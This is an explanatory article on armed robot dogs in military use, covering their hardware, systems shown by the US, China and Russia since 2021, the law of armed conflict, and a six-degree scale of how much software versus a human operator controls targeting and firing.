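# Armed robot dogs in military use: autonomy, human control and the dispute over lethal robots

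## What an armed robot dog is and how it differs from a remote-controlled gun

An armed robot dog is a quadruped, or four-legged ground robot, that carries a weapon, usually a rifle, a shotgun or a small launcher for grenades or rockets. It is roughly the size of a large dog and runs on a battery. A soldier sends it commands by radio from a tablet or handheld controller. Companies and armies have shown armed versions in public since 2021, but as of August 2026 armies had not yet deployed walking robots widely on battlefields, according to *How China Leveraged US Funding To Turn Robot Dogs Into $9 Billion*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

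Soldiers have long fired guns by remote control from vehicles and aircraft, so the dispute over armed robot dogs is mostly about software. Software already controls most of the walking and a growing part of the searching and aiming. Governments, manufacturers and campaigners disagree about how much of the decision to shoot software should ever make. In almost every public account of an existing model, a person gives the command to fire.

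The first military quadrupeds were pack animals. Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, began BigDog in 2005 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It weighed about 110 kg, ran on a petrol engine and could carry 150 kg over rough ground. Its successor, the Legged Squad Support System or LS3, was meant to carry at least 400 pounds (180 kg) behind a Marine patrol. *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo Mule Due to Noise Concerns* (Seck, 2015) reported that Marines tried the LS3 on a large exercise in 2014 and found that its lawnmower-like engine would give away their position. They also had no clear plan for repairing it, and by the end of 2015 they had put it into storage. An early version of Spot, a smaller electric robot from the same company, was quiet enough, but it could carry only about 40 pounds (18 kg) and a person had to steer it the whole time. Better motors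 then made electric robots more capable. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearbox and put the motors in the legs, which helped the robot sense the ground, and in 2019 a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented the Mini Cheetah, which could do backflips. NDTV traces two commercial lines to this work, which the US military helped fund: the rugged, expensive robots of Ghost Robotics in Philadelphia, and the cheap ones of Unitree in Hangzhou, which launched a $1,600 model in 2023 and sold 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025.

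### The parts of the machine

Ghost Robotics' main model, the Vision 60, is a convenient example because at least two arms companies have put weapons on it. According to Ghost Robotics' *Versatility in Motion*, the bare robot weighs 51 kg, is 95 cm long and stands 68.5 cm high. Each leg has three "back-drivable" motors, meaning that a push on the foot turns the motor, so the onboard computer can detect contact with the ground through the legs themselves.

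The robot relies largely on that sense of touch for balance. In The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*, Jiren Parikh, then the company's chief executive, said the software recalculates the forces for each leg 2,000 times a second. He said the company switches off the other sensors when the robot walks or climbs stairs, leaving it "completely blind", because a soldier needs a machine that keeps going when a camera fails.

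Navigation uses different equipment. The Vision 60 has five colour cameras, four depth sensors (which measure the distance to objects in front of them) and satellite positioning. It can use these to avoid obstacles, plan its footsteps over a kerb and repeat a route that an operator has recorded. If it has a lidar, a laser scanner that builds a map as the robot moves, it can also navigate without a satellite signal.

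The weapon is a separate module mounted on the robot's back. A rifle module from 2021 weighs 7.7 kg, has its own thermal camera and lets the operator load the gun or make it safe remotely, according to Silicon Canals' *Ghost Robotics robot gets rifle*. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Robotic Rifle* reports that the manufacturer offers the same series for aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and fixed posts, so such a module does not need a legged robot to carry it.

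Soldier Systems Daily's *AUSA 25* (2025) describes a later armed Vision 60, the CODiAQ from the weapons company Skyborne Technologies. It has a roll cage around the robot, a weapon on top, and a box of optics and electronics beneath the weapon. Software in the box recognises possible targets and does the ballistic calculation needed for the shot to land where the sight points. The operator drives the robot and fires the weapon from one control station over one radio link, so an enemy who jams the link interferes with both. Soldiers can fit the whole assembly to a standard Vision 60 in ten minutes.

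### What legs add and what they cost

Legs are useful on ground that stops wheels and tracks. According to Boston Dynamics' *About Spot*, the current Spot can climb steps up to 30 cm high, slopes of up to 30 degrees and ordinary building stairs. UVT's *Ghost Robotics Vision 60 Q-UGV* says that quadrupeds typically cross obstacles and gaps at four to eight times the speed of a tracked robot, and that a tracked robot trying to perch on a landing would probably teeter or fall off. UVT markets the Vision 60, so the speed figure is best treated as a seller's estimate. It also helps that the Vision 60 stands lower than most tables, though a small tracked robot can be lower still.

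Robot dogs can carry little weight. The Vision 60's rated payload is 10 kg, and the 2021 rifle module takes up about three quarters of it. The CODiAQ weighs 66 kg with a loaded grenade launcher, according to Skyborne Technologies' *CODiAQ*. If it is built on the standard 51 kg Vision 60, the cage, electronics and weapon together weigh about 15 kg, 50% more than the rated payload.

The armed robot also has less endurance. Ghost Robotics says the bare robot can walk continuously for 3.15 hours at 0.9 metres per second, a slow walking pace, and cover about 10 km. Skyborne gives the armed version 2 hours 15 minutes. The companies may have measured endurance differently, but the extra weight would be expected to cause a drop of roughly this size. When standing still, the bare robot can run its sensors, computer and radio for 21 hours. These figures suggest that the machine is better suited to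 guarding a place or making a short trip into a building than to keeping up with a patrol all day.

Recoil is harder to assess because neither Ghost Robotics nor Skyborne includes a recoil figure in its specifications. The nearest evidence comes from research on unarmed robots. *Flying Trot Control Method for Quadruped Robot Based on Trajectory Planning* (2022) explains that a running quadruped never has more than two feet on the ground, and that a knock from the side is more likely to topple it than one from the front. In the paper's simulation, a 1.5 kg pendulum struck a running robot on its flank. The body rolled by at most 0.05 radians, about three degrees, and was steady again less than a second after that peak. A gun that points straight ahead pushes the robot backwards, which it presumably withstands better than the sideways push from a gun turned to the side. Standing still or crouching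 should help in either case. Focus.ua's *Армия США получит первых боевых роботов-собак* describes a demonstration video in which the robot crouches before it shoots.

Noise ended the LS3 project. It is a smaller problem with electric motors, but twelve motors and four feet still make some noise, and Ghost Robotics publishes no noise level. Some designers now put wheels on the robot's legs, as on the Unitree AS2-W, described in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026).

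### Walking by itself, firing on command

The software that moves the robot and the software that works the weapon do not have to be equally autonomous. A robot can cross a yard, climb a staircase and take up a position with nobody steering, and still be unable to fire until a person presses a button. The Conversation reported that the first rifle-carrying model was semi-autonomous but its weapon had no autonomous capability. Ghost Robotics described tighter human control. It told Popular Science, in *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*, that a person had to operate both the robot and the weapon by hand, and that the robot used its limited autonomy to avoid obstacles and follow waypoints, which are map points the operator sets in advance.

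The word "autonomous" in a product announcement can therefore mislead. Skyborne Technologies (2025) announced at the launch of the CODiAQ that the quadruped "operates autonomously" so that the soldier can concentrate on the mission. This seems to refer to movement, since the company says in the same announcement that a single user runs the system from a handheld controller, and the "CO" in the product's name stands for "Controller-Operated".

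Lawyers also separate the two functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined, does not by itself put a weapon in that class. Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by AWS* that most definitions depend on the same two verbs, "select" and "engage". On this view, an armed robot dog that walks by itself but fires only on command is a remote-controlled weapon.

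### From detection to shot

Military writers divide an attack into a series of steps called the engagement sequence. Suppose a robot dog stands at a street corner and something moves at the far end of the street.

- **Detect:** notice that there is an object there at all, for instance a warm, moving shape.
- **Identify:** work out what it is, such as a person, and perhaps a person holding a rifle.
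- **Track:** follow it as it moves or passes behind a car.
- **Select:** pick it out, from everything else in view, as the thing to attack.
- **Decide:** judge whether to attack it, now, with this weapon.
- **Fire.**

Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons* points out that a person or a program can do each of these steps, and that the division between them can vary from step to step. The steps also overlap. In the same piece, the political scientist Heather Roff asks whether "select" in the Pentagon's definition really means "detect". This matters in practice because software that shows the operator one figure out of the twenty in the street has done part of the selecting, even though the operator makes the final choice.

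Three phrases describe the person's role in this sequence. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves each shot, though software may have found, tracked and suggested the target. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition in which the operator "can override the robots' actions". Automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles commonly work this way because there may be no time to approve each shot. *Out of the loop* means that nobody takes part after activation. The landmine is the simplest example, and the ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon for that reason, although it contains no artificial intelligence.

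Supervising an armed robot dog "on the loop", where it can fire unless a person stops it, would rely heavily on the radio link and the operator's attention. The operator would have to notice a mistake and get a stop command through before the gun fires, whereas an operator who must approve each shot can prevent it by doing nothing.

### Step by step beside a remote-controlled gun

The simplest remote-controlled gun is a machine gun on a small tracked vehicle with a camera and a radio, which an operator controls with a joystick. Its software does little more than relay commands. The table compares it with an armed robot dog that has the kind of software Ghost Robotics and Skyborne now advertise.

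| Step | Simple remote-controlled gun on tracks | Armed robot dog with current software |
|---|---|---|
| Move into position | Operator steers throughout | Operator steers or sets a route; software places the feet, keeps the balance and avoids obstacles |
| Detect | Operator searches the video | Software marks people and vehicles; operator also watches |
| Identify | Operator | Software suggests what the object is; operator judges |
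| Track | Operator keeps the sight on the target by hand | Software can follow the target |
| Select | Operator | Operator, often from what the software has marked |
| Decide | Operator | Operator |
| Fire | Operator sends the command | Operator sends the command; software has calculated the aim |

The bottom of the table hardly changes, which is why manufacturers describe these machines as remote-controlled. In the higher rows, the operator has moved from doing tasks to checking them. Skyborne Technologies advertises target recognition that supports "rapid engagement and lawful targeting", but the claim comes with no error rate to show how well the software performs.

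An engineer could install the same recognition software on the tracked vehicle, so none of this depends on having legs. Some of what looks new about robot dogs is new to small military robots in general. The controller isn't specific to robot dogs either. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UXV Technologies Discusses SRoC Integration Across Ground Aerial Unmanned Systems* shows one handheld unit and one radio system operating both the CODiAQ and a small drone.

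The division of labour in the right-hand column is also easier to change than the hardware. In 2021 Ghost Robotics told The War Zone that the rifle on its robot was entirely operator-controlled. By 2025 Skyborne was selling target recognition and tracking on the same model of robot. That step involved a new box of optics and electronics, but a further one might involve no new parts. Once a machine has a sight, a program that recognises people, a computer that calculates the aim and a gun that fires on an electronic signal, the operator's approval may be only a message that the computer waits for. If the computer no longer has to wait, the operator goes from being in the loop to being on it or out of it. The robot would look the same to an enemy, an arms inspector or anyone watching a video. In the footage that Focus.ua describes, a red square closes around an object and then the weapon fires.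 A viewer could not tell from those images alone whether a person had given the command.

This worry is older than robot dogs. FlightGlobal's *Software regulation challenges UCAV proliferation* raised it about armed drones, noting that a state could buy a system legally and modify it afterwards. In Inverse's *Ground War Will Be Autonomous* (2016), Peter Asaro, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, asked how easily an update could make a remote-controlled tank autonomous. However, engineers can put a safeguard in the firing circuit that software alone cannot bypass, although the published specifications of the Vision 60 and the CODiAQ mention none. Even an easy change may not work well, because the recognition software would have to be right with nobody checking it.

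### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has no special rules for legged robots, but its general rules apply to any weapon. Three of these rules come up throughout the dispute over these machines. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* lists all three among the core principles that bind the use of autonomous weapons.

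*Distinction* is the duty to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A combatant who is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, is also protected. In the engagement sequence, this duty applies mainly to identifying and selecting targets.

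*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Even if a robot dog correctly identifies an armed fighter in a doorway, an attack could still be disproportionate if a family is behind the door.

*Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. This duty applies from planning up to the moment of firing.

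The ICRC interprets all three duties as falling on people, who cannot hand over the legal judgement to a machine. The operator of a remote-controlled gun can make that judgement about one target shortly before firing. With an autonomous weapon, the ICRC argues, the attack begins at activation, so the commander must by then have assessed every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active.

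## Armed robot dogs built and tested since 2021

Most public information about armed robot dogs comes from their manufacturers, the armies that try them and, in China's case, state television. Outside observers usually work from the same press releases and film, which tend to make a robot look closer to combat use than it is. It therefore helps to separate four kinds of event. At a display, a company or army shows a robot carrying a weapon that may never have fired. In a trial or exercise, troops or engineers operate the robot, sometimes with live ammunition. Fielding means that ordinary units keep it as part of their equipment, and combat use means that they have taken it into a real fight. Nearly every public event since 2021 has been a display, a trial or an exercise.

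### United States

The first armed quadruped shown in public seems to have been the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle, or SPUR, which Ghost Robotics and the gun maker SWORD International displayed at an Army trade convention in Washington in October 2021. SPUR was a Vision 60 with a 6.5 mm rifle module on its back. A product card that circulated at the show listed the rifle's range as 1,200 metres, but Ghost Robotics later told The War Zone that it had not provided the card, so the origin of the figure is doubtful. The company said the operator had full control of the weapon. The War Zone suggested at the time that later versions might detect and lock on to targets, because gunsights with those functions were already on sale.

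In July 2023 the US Army showed lawmakers a Vision 60 under the name "lone wolf". Roaten reported in *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry* that the Army had already attached an M4A1 carbine, a short infantry rifle, to the robot and was considering the newer XM7. Bhavanjot Singh, a manager at the Army's development command, described the robot as a "battle buddy" for soldiers on foot. The Army hoped to make it cheap enough to risk losing.

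Two months later, Marines and the Office of Naval Research launched an M72 anti-tank rocket from a four-legged robot they called a "robotic goat" at Twentynine Palms, California, according to a Marine Corps account, *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center* (Bray, 2023). In Air Force Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023), the officer in charge of the group's technology section explained that a remote trigger would let the Marine stay behind cover while the weapon went forward. Neither account mentions software that finds targets, so the weapon seems to have been purely remote-controlled. The robot looked like a Chinese commercial model.

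In 2024 the Marines' special operations command was testing two Vision 60s armed with SENTRY, a weapon system from Onyx Industries, Altman and Parken (2024) reported in *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators*. One fired 7.62 mm ammunition and the other the same 6.5 mm round as the SPUR. Eric Shell, who runs business development at Onyx, said the command was using the robots in tunnels and to guard perimeters. According to Shell, the system scans its surroundings, detects drones, people and vehicles, and locks on to them. It then alerts the operator, who decides whether to shoot. Shell said the operator could be anywhere in the world, but Onyx gave no range for the guns.

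The command replied the next day that it was evaluating the robot dog but was "not fielding this capability at this time", and that a weapon was only one of the things the robot might carry. It also cautioned that Onyx's comments might reflect the company's current or future products more than the command's plans. The evaluation is therefore well documented, but the descriptions of the software and the tunnel work rely on Onyx's account.

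The Army's next version had a turret, so the gun could point away from the direction the robot faced. The Army demonstrated it at Fort Drum, New York, in July and August 2024, during a counter-drone exercise called Operation Hard Kill. The weapon was an AR-15-type carbine with a large electronic sight. Trevithick (2024), in *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones*, observed that people in the Army's video seemed to be controlling the gun from tablets. Trevithick thought some automated targeting would be highly desirable against drones, which are small and fast, but could not determine how much this turret had. The Army did not publish a range.

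In September the Army took what appears to be the same turret to a test site in Saudi Arabia. *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) at first presented this as another counter-drone test. US Army Central then corrected the account, saying that the robot was one of several systems at the site not meant to stop drones and that its gun had fired at several static ground targets. Static targets are much easier to hit than flying drones or moving people, so the test gives little idea of how good the aiming software is. It does show that a gun introduced as a defence against drones was being fired at ground targets about a month later. The Army's development command had said earlier, when asked about its plans for a rifle-carrying robot, that such demonstrations do not necessarily lead to a formal programme.

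The American project closest to regular service is CODiAQ, which Skyborne Technologies offers with a 40 mm grenade launcher or a 12-gauge shotgun for firing at targets and breaching doors. In *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*, White reports that a spokesperson for US Special Operations Command confirmed the command was considering both weapons. White's other sources thought the launcher might hold up to five rounds and the shotgun up to ten. Skyborne mentions "extended standoff", the ability to shoot from further away, but gives no distance.

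In May 2026 Skyborne Technologies (2026) announced that the CODiAQ had received a limited safety release from the Pentagon, after independent government testing at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The release allows operational tests and "combat evaluations" of the robot. The company did not explain the second term, which could mean anything from a realistic exercise to use in an actual operation. Several special operations units and one unnamed foreign ally had requested the evaluations. The $6.5 million contract provides 14 robots, 28 weapon modules, training and two years of support, or about $464,000 per robot with everything included. The government's programme manager expected to deliver the robots and begin live-fire training in October 2026, but neither the company nor the command seems to have announced since then that this happened.

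Skyborne's announcement is not entirely consistent about who fires. The company promises "operator in the loop control", a phrase that Taylor (2026) repeated on the company's authority in *Armed robotic quadruped to undergo special operations evaluations*. But it also says its targeting software allows "human supervised employment" of the weapons, which could also describe an operator who is only on the loop. The robot's name and single-user controller make the in-the-loop reading more likely, though a buyer would still want to confirm it in the technical documents.

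### China

China's armed robot dog became widely known in May 2024, during the Golden Dragon exercise with Cambodia. The robot carried a version of the QBZ-95, a 5.8 mm assault rifle, and practised breaking into a defended position with infantry. Reports of the exercise are clearer about the weapon and the robot's role than about the software, the range or who fired the rifle. Footage of the exercise caused some alarm in the United States. A month later, Shane (2024) reported in *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* that lawmakers wanted the military to examine the threat.

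China South Industries Group, a state arms company, displayed a sturdier machine, the "robot wolf", at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. It presented several of them as a team with separate jobs, including a shooter with a rifle. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese newspaper article about the show that credited unmanned systems with limited autonomous decision-making. That phrase is vague and could refer to choosing a path or choosing a target.

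During 2025 the robot wolf went from being displayed at exhibitions to being used in army exercises. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) lists the drills by Chinese forces responsible for the border with India. In March a unit in southern Xinjiang used a wolf armed with a QBZ-95 rifle in snowy mountains, alongside an ordinary Unitree robot that carried supplies and scouted. In July a brigade of the 76th Group Army, a large formation based mainly in Qinghai and Gansu, practised a full attack with robot wolves, drones, infantry fighting vehicles and tanks. In December troops in Tibet held a drill above 4,300 metres in which robot dogs scouted, cleared mines, attacked with weapons and carried medical supplies.

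Arab News' *Dogs of war* (2025) cites an August 2025 report by the state broadcaster CCTV that the wolves could make precision strikes from up to 100 metres away. The accompanying film showed them climbing stairs and attacking dummies. An infantry rifle can normally hit a target several times further away, so the limit probably comes from the robot's sight or from how steadily it can hold the gun. In September the army paraded its newest quadrupeds through Beijing. The parade was good evidence that the leadership wanted people to see the robots, but not of how well they shoot.

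On 25 October 2025, according to Younten, robot wolves armed with rifles and rocket launchers led a beach assault exercise aimed at Taiwan. Singleton and colleagues collect Chinese claims about the use of these robots in such assaults. Lidar and thermal cameras feed an onboard computer, which can reportedly detect and track targets within about 150 metres of enemy positions and prepare to engage them. The robot is also said to carry about 20 kg, work for nearly two hours and survive up to 30 minutes under water. A brigade leader in the Chinese marines said its laser mapping helps it cross minefields, rubble and coastal obstacles. Singleton and colleagues work for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and want the United States to hold back China's robotics industry, which gives them some reason to take the claims at face value. Their material comes mostly from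 Chinese media.

In March 2026 CCTV broadcast street-fighting footage in the documentary *Unmanned Competition*. It presented a new generation of robot wolves that exchange information directly, so one soldier can command a group without steering each robot. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* says soldiers can give orders by voice, with a glove that reads hand movements, or with a small control stick on their rifles. The armed model can carry small missiles, grenade launchers or automatic weapons. According to the same article, the robots can identify and aim at targets by themselves but need a person's confirmation to strike.

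Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, described a CCTV documentary of 31 July 2026 in which a robot wolf with a portable rocket launcher took part in an amphibious operation with army troops. The Chinese military commentator Zhang Xuefeng presented the launcher as a new development because earlier wolves had mainly carried guns. However, Younten's account of the October 2025 exercise suggests that rocket launchers had already appeared by then. The drill in the documentary may also have taken place before the broadcast date. The film did not make clear how far away the target was or who fired.

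The newspaper also thought that CCTV had its audience in mind. The series marked the army's 99th anniversary, at a time when a purge had damaged morale, and the landing scenes could put psychological pressure on Taiwan. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, had similarly seen the 2025 footage partly as a way to build national pride and intimidate opponents. A broadcaster with these aims has little reason to show a robot wolf falling over or shooting at the wrong target, though this doesn't mean that the robots are fake.

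Udinmwen adds a separate sighting from mid-2026, of an armed version of Unitree's wheeled-legged AS2-W at joint military drills in or near Mongolia.

In December 2026 Global Times, a state newspaper, reported on two further models at the 16th Airshow China. The first is a robotic wolf with a belt-fed shotgun for shooting down drones. The gun holds up to 100 rounds, compared with a little over 20 for an ordinary shotgun, and CCTV puts its range against drones at 100 metres. The other, the "robotic tiger", is much bulkier and stands about as high as a woman's shoulder. It can carry a 93 mm rocket launcher and a 25 mm automatic grenade launcher. Global Times gave no range for the tiger. It said that people mainly operate such platforms by remote control, directing the weapons at designated targets from a safer place.

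### How a Chinese pack divides its work

A pack is a team of robots with different equipment. In the pack CCTV described in 2025, a "pack leader" goes first, gathers information about targets and sends back images. Some robots behind it shoot and others carry ammunition and supplies. Chinese military commentators also mention a formation in which two robots advance and a third stays in reserve. Photographs reproduced by Singleton and colleagues show robots moving in a triangle ahead of the soldiers, so that the robots are shot at first.

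By 2026 a Chinese company was offering a separate model for each of these roles. Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article, quotes Zeng Kan, a project manager at the state arms company China North Industries Group, who offers foreign buyers the Yuxue for attack, the Anying for reconnaissance and the Jidi for carrying supplies (Tom's Hardware calls them Bloody, Shadow and Polar). Each can carry 25 kg and run at up to 15 km/h, with at least two hours on a battery that soldiers can swap. The China Daily article gives their weapons' range as "hundreds of meters". This is well above the 100 metres in the CCTV report, perhaps because it includes grenade launchers and very small missiles as well as rifles.

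The article also contains the clearest Chinese statement about firing. Once the robots lock on to a target, they send information to their human controllers and wait for permission to fire. This puts a human in the loop and closely matches how Onyx described the system the US Marines tried in 2024.

Dividing the roles makes this arrangement harder to assess than a single robot. If the reconnaissance model finds a target and the attack model shoots at it, the controller may be approving the shot from the reconnaissance model's pictures, taken from another angle and perhaps some seconds earlier. One controller may also receive requests to fire from several robots at about the same time. The published descriptions leave out how the controls handle either situation, and what happens if the radio link fails after the robot has locked on. It is also unclear whether a physical lock or only a software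 setting keeps the weapon from firing until the controller responds.

Analysts disagree somewhat about how firmly the Chinese army holds to the rule. Younten, drawing on another analyst's work, says that in mixed teams of soldiers and machines, the army aims to assist human decisions, not replace them. Singleton and colleagues find that Chinese military writing describes a broader handover, in which commanders set goals and limits and machines carry out the operation. However, one article they cite for this has a title about foreign militaries, so it is weak evidence of China's own policy. They also find that the open literature contains much less on how to keep reliable human oversight than on what the robots can do, and this seems the safer conclusion.

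Chinese commentators expect the human role to shrink. Song Zhongping, a military analyst quoted in Global Times's airshow report, named less reliance on remote control and accurate identification of friend and foe as the two main directions for future ground robots. Tom's Hardware says researchers are working towards "large-scale full autonomy" for combined groups of drones and robots. These are aims, and if accurate identification is still being developed in late 2026, it would be rash to assume that present models have it.

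### Russia's M-81

Russia showed its M-81 at the Army-2022 arms fair near Moscow in August 2022. It was a small four-legged robot in a black cloth cover, with an anti-tank rocket launcher on its back. Observers soon noticed that it looked like a commercial Chinese robot. TWZ's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* says that the American "robotic goat" of 2023 was based on a similar, possibly identical model, which had appeared in Russia with a rocket launcher and with a submachine gun.

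The M-81 is best treated as a display model. There is no good public evidence that the Russian army adopted it, and its makers did not publish its range or explain in detail how an operator would aim and fire. Even the American test of a comparable robot showed only that it could launch one type of rocket by remote trigger.

### Fielding and combat use

Younten makes the strongest claim that armed robot dogs are already in regular service, arguing that the Chinese army has made them part of standing doctrine in every major formation facing India. Younten also describes the robotic arms race in western China as a fact. The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. Eight of the nine entries in Younten's table are exercises, demonstrations or field evaluations, and several of those involve robots that only scouted or carried supplies. The ninth is a Chinese media report that the 76th Group Army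 planned to give robot wolves to several of its brigades. Younten acknowledges that all the primary sources are state media or official military accounts, and cites research which found that many ordinary Chinese units lack the skill and confidence to use autonomous equipment in realistic conditions.

Singleton and colleagues cite public tenders in which Chinese military institutions and the paramilitary police sought robot-dog services. The tenders show that these forces are spending money on quadrupeds, though not necessarily armed ones. The repeated drills by different formations make limited fielding in China plausible, and more likely than in the United States, where the special operations command was still preparing to evaluate 14 robots in 2026. It is unclear how many armed robot wolves Chinese units have, or whether soldiers take them on border patrols.

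Israeli forces have sent unarmed robot dogs into buildings and tunnels in Gaza to look for people and explosives, and Ukrainian units have tried them as scouts near the front. In 2024, India sent about 100 to its high border areas for surveillance and to carry supplies, according to Younten. Most of the ground robots that have fired weapons in Ukraine run on wheels or tracks.

As of early December 2026, no reliable public report appears to document an armed robot dog killing anyone. Special operations units rarely publish what they do, so a death could have gone unreported. But China and the American manufacturers have eagerly publicised their machines, and the targets they describe are dummies, range targets and static objects. The arguments about these robots therefore rest on what the designs make possible and on experience with other weapons.

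The table sets out the main systems. "Not stated" means that the public accounts discussed above give no usable information.

| System | Weapon and claimed range | Targeting software | Who fires, and who says so | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR, US, 2021 | 6.5 mm rifle; 1,200 m on a card the maker did not provide | None | Operator (maker) | Display |
| M-81, Russia, 2022 | Rocket launcher; range not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Display |
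| "Robotic goat", US, 2023 | M72 rocket; range not stated | None mentioned | Marine with a remote trigger (Marine officer) | Live-fire trial |
| Vision 60 with SENTRY, US, 2024 | 7.62 mm or 6.5 mm rifle; range not stated | Detects and locks on to people, vehicles and drones | Operator (supplier) | Evaluation |
| "Lone Wolf" turret, US, 2024 | AR-15-type carbine; range not stated | Some AI reported, extent unclear | Apparently an operator with a tablet (outside observer) | Live-fire trials |
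| Rifle-carrying dog, China, 2024 | QBZ-95 rifle; range not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Exercise with Cambodia |
| Robot wolf, China, 2024 onwards | Rifle, grenade launcher or small missiles; 100 m (state TV), "hundreds of meters" (state press) | Finds targets and locks on | Controller gives permission (state press, from an interview with the maker) | Displays and exercises; limited fielding plausible |
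| CODiAQ, US, 2025 onwards | 40 mm grenade launcher or 12-gauge shotgun; range not stated | Recognises and tracks targets, calculates aim | Operator (maker) | Cleared for operational and combat evaluation |
| Wolf with rocket launcher, China, broadcast July 2026 | Portable rocket launcher; range not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Landing exercise |
| Wolf with shotgun, China, 2026 | Belt-fed shotgun; 100 m against drones | Not stated | Mainly remote control (state media) | Display |
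| "Robotic tiger", China, 2026 | 93 mm rocket launcher and 25 mm grenade launcher; range not stated | Not stated | Mainly remote control (state media) | Display |

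## Degrees of autonomy in aiming and firing

An operator who "fires" an armed robot dog may have found the target, aimed the gun and sent the command, or may only have approved a target suggested by the software. The scale below separates six such arrangements as a reading aid and is not an official standard. One robot can operate at several degrees of autonomy, for example by shooting at small drones automatically but requiring an operator's approval before shooting at people.

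All six cases use the same imagined scene. A robot dog with a rifle on its back stands at a street corner. Its operator sits two streets away with a tablet, which receives video from the robot and sends it commands by radio. At the far end of the street, a man steps out of a doorway holding a long, thin object that could be a rifle or a pipe.

| Degree | Detect | Identify | Track | Select | Decide | Fire |
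|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Person aims and fires | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Software steadies the aim or holds a track | Person | Person | Software | Person | Person | Person; software may time the shot |
| 3. Software nominates, person approves | Software | Software suggests, person judges | Software | Software proposes, person accepts or rejects | Person | Person gives the command, software aims |
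| 4. Software fires unless a person stops it | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software, subject to a veto | Software |
| 5. Person authorises a class of target in a set area and time | Software | Software, using a person's description | Software | Software, within the class | Person in advance for the class; software in each case | Software |
| 6. Software chooses without such limits | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

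### When a person approves every shot

At degree 1 the robot is a remote-controlled weapon. The operator sees the man on the screen, judges what he is holding, turns the gun to follow him and sends the command to fire. If the link fails, the gun can't fire, because nothing on board can replace the operator. The likely errors are human ones that the equipment makes worse. A pipe can look like a rifle in a small, grainy picture. The picture also arrives late. A man walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 70 cm during a half-second delay, so a shot aimed at his image could miss him and hit somebody else.

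At degree 2, the operator still chooses the target, but the software does some of the aiming. The operator marks a man on the screen, and the software keeps the gun on him as he walks and the robot sways. It may also delay the shot until the gun lines up. This introduces a new danger. If a second person crosses in front of the man, the software may start following the wrong one, and an operator who fires without checking will shoot the wrong person. If the robot loses its link to the operator, it normally keeps following the target but cannot fire. The designer must decide in advance whether the robot fires or cancels if the link fails after the operator's command but before the shot.

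Degree 3 is target nomination. The software searches the street, draws a box around the man, labels him as armed and prompts the operator to accept or reject him as a target. If the link fails, the robot holds its fire, provided its designers have made it treat no response as a rejection. A short interruption can be more dangerous than a long one, because a delayed approval may reach the robot after the man has put the object down. A careful design would therefore make approvals expire after a moment. The operator may also accept a wrong label because the software suggested it, or overlook something the software didn't mark, such as a child in the doorway behind the man.

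### When the robot can fire without approval

At degree 4, the software classifies the man as a fighter and announces that it will fire in, say, three seconds unless the operator stops it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected ships from missiles since 1980, can go from search to firing without operator input, as Sari notes. Such guns have mostly been used where there are few civilians. A street contains many more things that software could mistake for a target.

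The typical error at this degree is a late veto, as when the operator recognises the pipe after three and a half seconds. If the link breaks, no veto can arrive in time. Designers can address this by making the robot hold its fire whenever it stops receiving a "still connected" signal, but then an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. An army that expects jamming therefore has a reason to leave the safeguard out, in which case the robot carries on unsupervised when the link is lost.

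At degree 5, a person authorises attacks on a whole class of targets in advance. For example, a commander might authorise the robot to shoot people carrying rifles in a particular street between 2:00 and 2:30 in the morning. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a discussion paper for the British campaign organisation Article 36, describes a process in which sensors collect data, a computer analyses it and the weapon applies force, all without human engagement. The "target profile" is the pattern that triggers the use of force. The Israeli Harpy drone already works this way. It searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval. Its target profile, a hostile radar signal, is much narrower than "a person with a rifle".

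At degree 5, the robot may still fire after losing its link, which is much of the attraction. But without the link, nobody can call it back if a family comes home at ten past two. Other errors occur when the description fits someone who should not be shot, such as the man with the pipe, a police officer, or a fighter trying to surrender with a rifle still slung over one shoulder. A navigation fault could also put the robot in the next street, which the commander never checked.

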